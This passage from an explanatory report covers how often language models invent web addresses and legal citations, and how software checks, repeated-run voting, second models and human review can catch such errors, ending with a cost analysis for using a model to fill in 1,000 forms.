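Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a tool that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses the tool found broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely invented, possibly because it includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped.

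The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the broken share. The model also has to act on the tool's warnings. The small GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds.

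Invented web addresses are now rarer in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited addresses were invented. But in answers that used search, at least 15–20% of the individual claims had no support in any page the search returned. An AI judge also rated those claims less accurate.

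Search doesn't always make an answer better. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 requests to four models. For the requests on which each model chose to search, they compared its answers with and without search. Average accuracy, on a scale up to 5, rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3 but fell from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.3 searched on only 140 requests and Claude on 825, so Claude may often have searched when it didn't need to.

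### Searching a complete collection of Thai law

Capable models almost never invent citations when they search a complete collection instead of the open web. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court cases and gave them a tool that searches Thai statutes. Each of the 13 proprietary models (which their developers don't release for others to run) invented 0.0% of the statute sections it cited, after rounding. The models cited sections by copying identifiers from the retrieved text, so they had little opportunity to invent any.

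The best models almost never invented sections, even without the search tool. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory without inventing any, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Search helped GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal more. It invented 11.1% of the sections it cited from memory and 0.0% with the tool. The small Qwen3-8B had the same tool but never used it, and invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

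A cited section may exist but be the wrong one for the case. Only 36% to 61% of the sections that the proprietary models cited were among those the court had relied on. Many of the extra sections were related law, which makes the errors less serious. In the answers with the most extra citations, 78% of the extras came from the same act as a section the court had used.

The wording can also be out of date. In a separate experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the right sections, but in today's wording rather than that in force when the court decided. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the models' scores fell by 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, although they still cited nearly the same sections. A program that checks only whether a section exists would miss this problem.

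### Checks by ordinary software

Correctly formatted answers can still contain wrong values, so a useful check compares the values with something outside the answer. For a reference, the check would compare its title and authors with an index entry.

In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that searches an academic index for the real paper closest to a given reference. They gave it 100 invented references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It labelled 66 as likely inventions and 28 as partial matches, and passed the other six as real.

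Authors' names were the best clue that a reference was invented. The program could read author names in 47 of the references it labelled as likely inventions, and in 45 of those the names hardly matched those of the closest real paper. Titles were much less useful because many inventions had titles close to those of real papers. The program still gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. If it can't read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score for them too. An invented reference with a real paper's title and no readable authors or journal would therefore get the maximum score. A stricter program would not pass a reference without authors.

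The test contained no genuine references, so it doesn't show how often the program flags those by mistake. Even a low rate would matter. Suppose ten of 1,000 references are made up, and the program flags 94% of those and 5% of the real ones. It will flag about nine made-up references and 50 real ones, so someone has to check each flagged reference before rejecting it.

When a model extracts a list from a text, the tester can ask it to quote the source line for each item. A program then checks that the line occurs in the right part of the text and contains the item. For the apple pie, this would catch both the vanilla extract and the cloves. The program can also flag any line of the recipe that the model didn't quote. That would reveal the missing egg without an answer key, though it would also flag lines that contain no ingredients.

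Comparing totals is another simple check. If a receipt lists items at $12.40, $8.15 and $3.20, the total should be $23.75. If a model copies the second price as $8.51, its list will add up to $24.11. The difference is 36 cents, and a difference divisible by 9 often means that two neighbouring digits have changed places. The total has to come from the receipt, because a model that adds up its own wrong figures will produce a matching total. The check also misses two prices that are copied correctly but onto each other's lines.

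### Repeated runs with a vote

When no outside record is available, the user can run the same request several times and keep the majority answer. Suppose a model judges whether an ingredient belongs in a recipe and is right 80% of the time. If errors in different runs are independent, all three of three runs will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two will be right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority answer is therefore right about 90% of the time.

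| Chance of being right in one run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |

Voting makes a model's more likely answer win more often, even when that answer is wrong. This doesn't always show up in the model's average accuracy. If a model is right 97% of the time on three quarters of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, its average is 80%. A vote of three raises accuracy on the easy items to 99.7% and lowers it on the hard ones to 22%, so the average is still 80%. Voting therefore can't correct a mistake that a model makes in most of its runs, such as Gemma's repeated denial that the pie contained egg.

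When a question has many possible answers, voting across repeated runs can pick the right one even if most runs are wrong. A right answer that appears in 40% of runs will usually get the most votes, given enough runs, if the wrong answers are all different. Invented details often vary between runs, so voting is more useful against them than against a misreading that the model repeats.

For lists and forms, voting on each item works better than voting on the whole answer. If a form has ten fields and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, 60% of single runs will be completely right. Taking the majority answer from three runs for each field raises that to 93%, if the errors are independent. Voting on whole forms would often produce no winner, because each run might have a different mistake. But a reference is better voted on as a whole, because separate votes on its fields could combine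 one paper's authors with another's DOI.

Three runs cost about three times as much as one, but the choice of model can affect the cost more. In the Thai test, GPT-6.1 Sol cost 13 cents per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $1.16, so three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about a third as much as one run of Claude Fable 5.1.

### Asking a second model

A second model may make different mistakes, but the two models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because different developers train on much of the same text and both models receive the same request. If a letter gives two dates and doesn't say which one the form needs, both models may choose the wrong one.

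Even a few shared errors can greatly increase how often two models are wrong together. Suppose each model gets 5% of fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of fields. If 2% of fields cause errors in both models, both will be wrong at least eight times as often, and they may well give the same wrong value.

Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of the single-stage and two-stage remedies provides some indirect evidence of shared errors. In 86.3% of the cases where both remedies left a field wrong, the type of error was the same. The comparison used the same models with both remedies, so it shows that hard items stay hard under a new method. It doesn't show whether different models make the same mistakes.

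Models that search different sources may be more independent of each other. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the main sources for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's search results. A second model can also help expose pure guesses, such as the different wrong meanings that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave for PGGB. Agreement between models is better evidence when many wrong answers are possible than when there are only two options.

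### Human review

A person can compare an answer with its source and notice problems that no program is set up to detect, but people also often miss plausible errors. According to Neralla and colleagues, three to five expert referees had missed each of the 100 invented references in their test. Referees mainly judge the research and may never look up a reference, so this is weak evidence about people whose job is to check, and an employer can't use it to estimate how many wrong values a clerk would catch when comparing forms with letters.

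An employer can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as a plausible but wrong age range or an ingredient from the next recipe, because obvious errors would inflate the catch rate.

Reviewers who see the model's answer first may accept it too easily, especially after a long run of correct forms. To avoid this, they can enter the value from the source before seeing the model's answer, as in double entry. This takes longer, so it makes sense to limit it to the fields where a mistake would do the most harm.

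### A release decision for 1,000 forms

Whether all this checking is worth the money depends on a few numbers, which the user has to estimate for the task. Suppose a company wants to fill in 1,000 forms from letters, and these figures apply:

- The model costs $0.10 per form.
- A clerk costs $2 per form and gets 2% of the forms wrong.
- Checking a form costs $0.50 and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Correcting a wrong form costs another $0.50.
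- A wrong form that nobody catches costs $20 to sort out later.

If the model gets 5% of the forms wrong, using it without checks costs $100 for the model and $1,000 for the 50 wrong forms. With every form checked, the company pays $100 for the model, $500 for checking, $20 to correct 40 forms and $200 for the ten that slip through, or $820 in total. The table gives the total for this case and three others:

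| Wrong forms from the model | Cost of an uncaught error | Model, no checks | Model, all checked | Clerk, no checks | Clerk, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | **$300** | $644 | $2,400 | $2,588 |
| 5% | $20 | $1,100 | **$820** | $2,400 | $2,588 |
| 50% | $20 | $10,100 | $2,800 | **$2,400** | $2,588 |
| 5% | $500 | $25,100 | $5,620 | $12,000 | **$4,508** |

Checking every form pays when the share of wrong forms is above:

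cost of checking ÷ (catch rate × (cost of an uncaught error − cost of a correction))

Here that is 0.50 ÷ (0.8 × 19.50), or 3.2%. At $20 per uncaught error, the clerk becomes cheaper than the checked model only when the model gets more than about 41% of the forms wrong. That error rate is plausible for difficult material. GPT-5.4 got every field right in fewer than half of its answers on the Wikipedia test, although the marking was strict. At $500, the clerk with checks is already cheaper when the model gets 5% of the forms wrong.

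Checking a random part of the forms is never the cheapest way to correct errors in this example. Every check has the same cost and saves the same amount on average, so if one check is worthwhile, they all are. Checking selected forms can be cheaper. Suppose the company runs the model twice and the answers differ on 150 forms, which include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. About 27% of those 150 forms are wrong, which is above the 3.2% threshold, while only 1.2% of the rest are wrong. Checking only the 150 brings the total cost to $651, including $200 for the two runs.

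A random sample is still useful for estimating the error rate. If five of 100 forms are wrong, the 95% range is 2.2% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is above 3.2%. A sample of about 400 forms with the same share of errors would be enough. For a single batch of 1,000, the company might as well check every form, but a sample of 400 is worthwhile if similar forms arrive every month. Reviewers need to be especially careful with the sample, because missing a fifth of the wrong forms would make the error rate look too low.

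If no person will see the output, the choice becomes one between the unchecked model and a clerk. At $20 per error, the model is cheaper than the clerk as long as it gets fewer than 11.5% of the forms wrong. But errors often cost more when nobody checks the output, because the company may pay a wrong amount before anyone notices. If an error then costs $500, the model has to get fewer than about 0.9% of the forms wrong to be cheaper than a clerk whose work someone checks. The company would need about 340 test forms without an error to show that.

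Software checks matter more here because they are the only way to stop an error before it takes effect. A form that fails a check should go to a person or stay unprocessed. The company should also keep checking a small random sample after release, in case an update changes the model's error rate.
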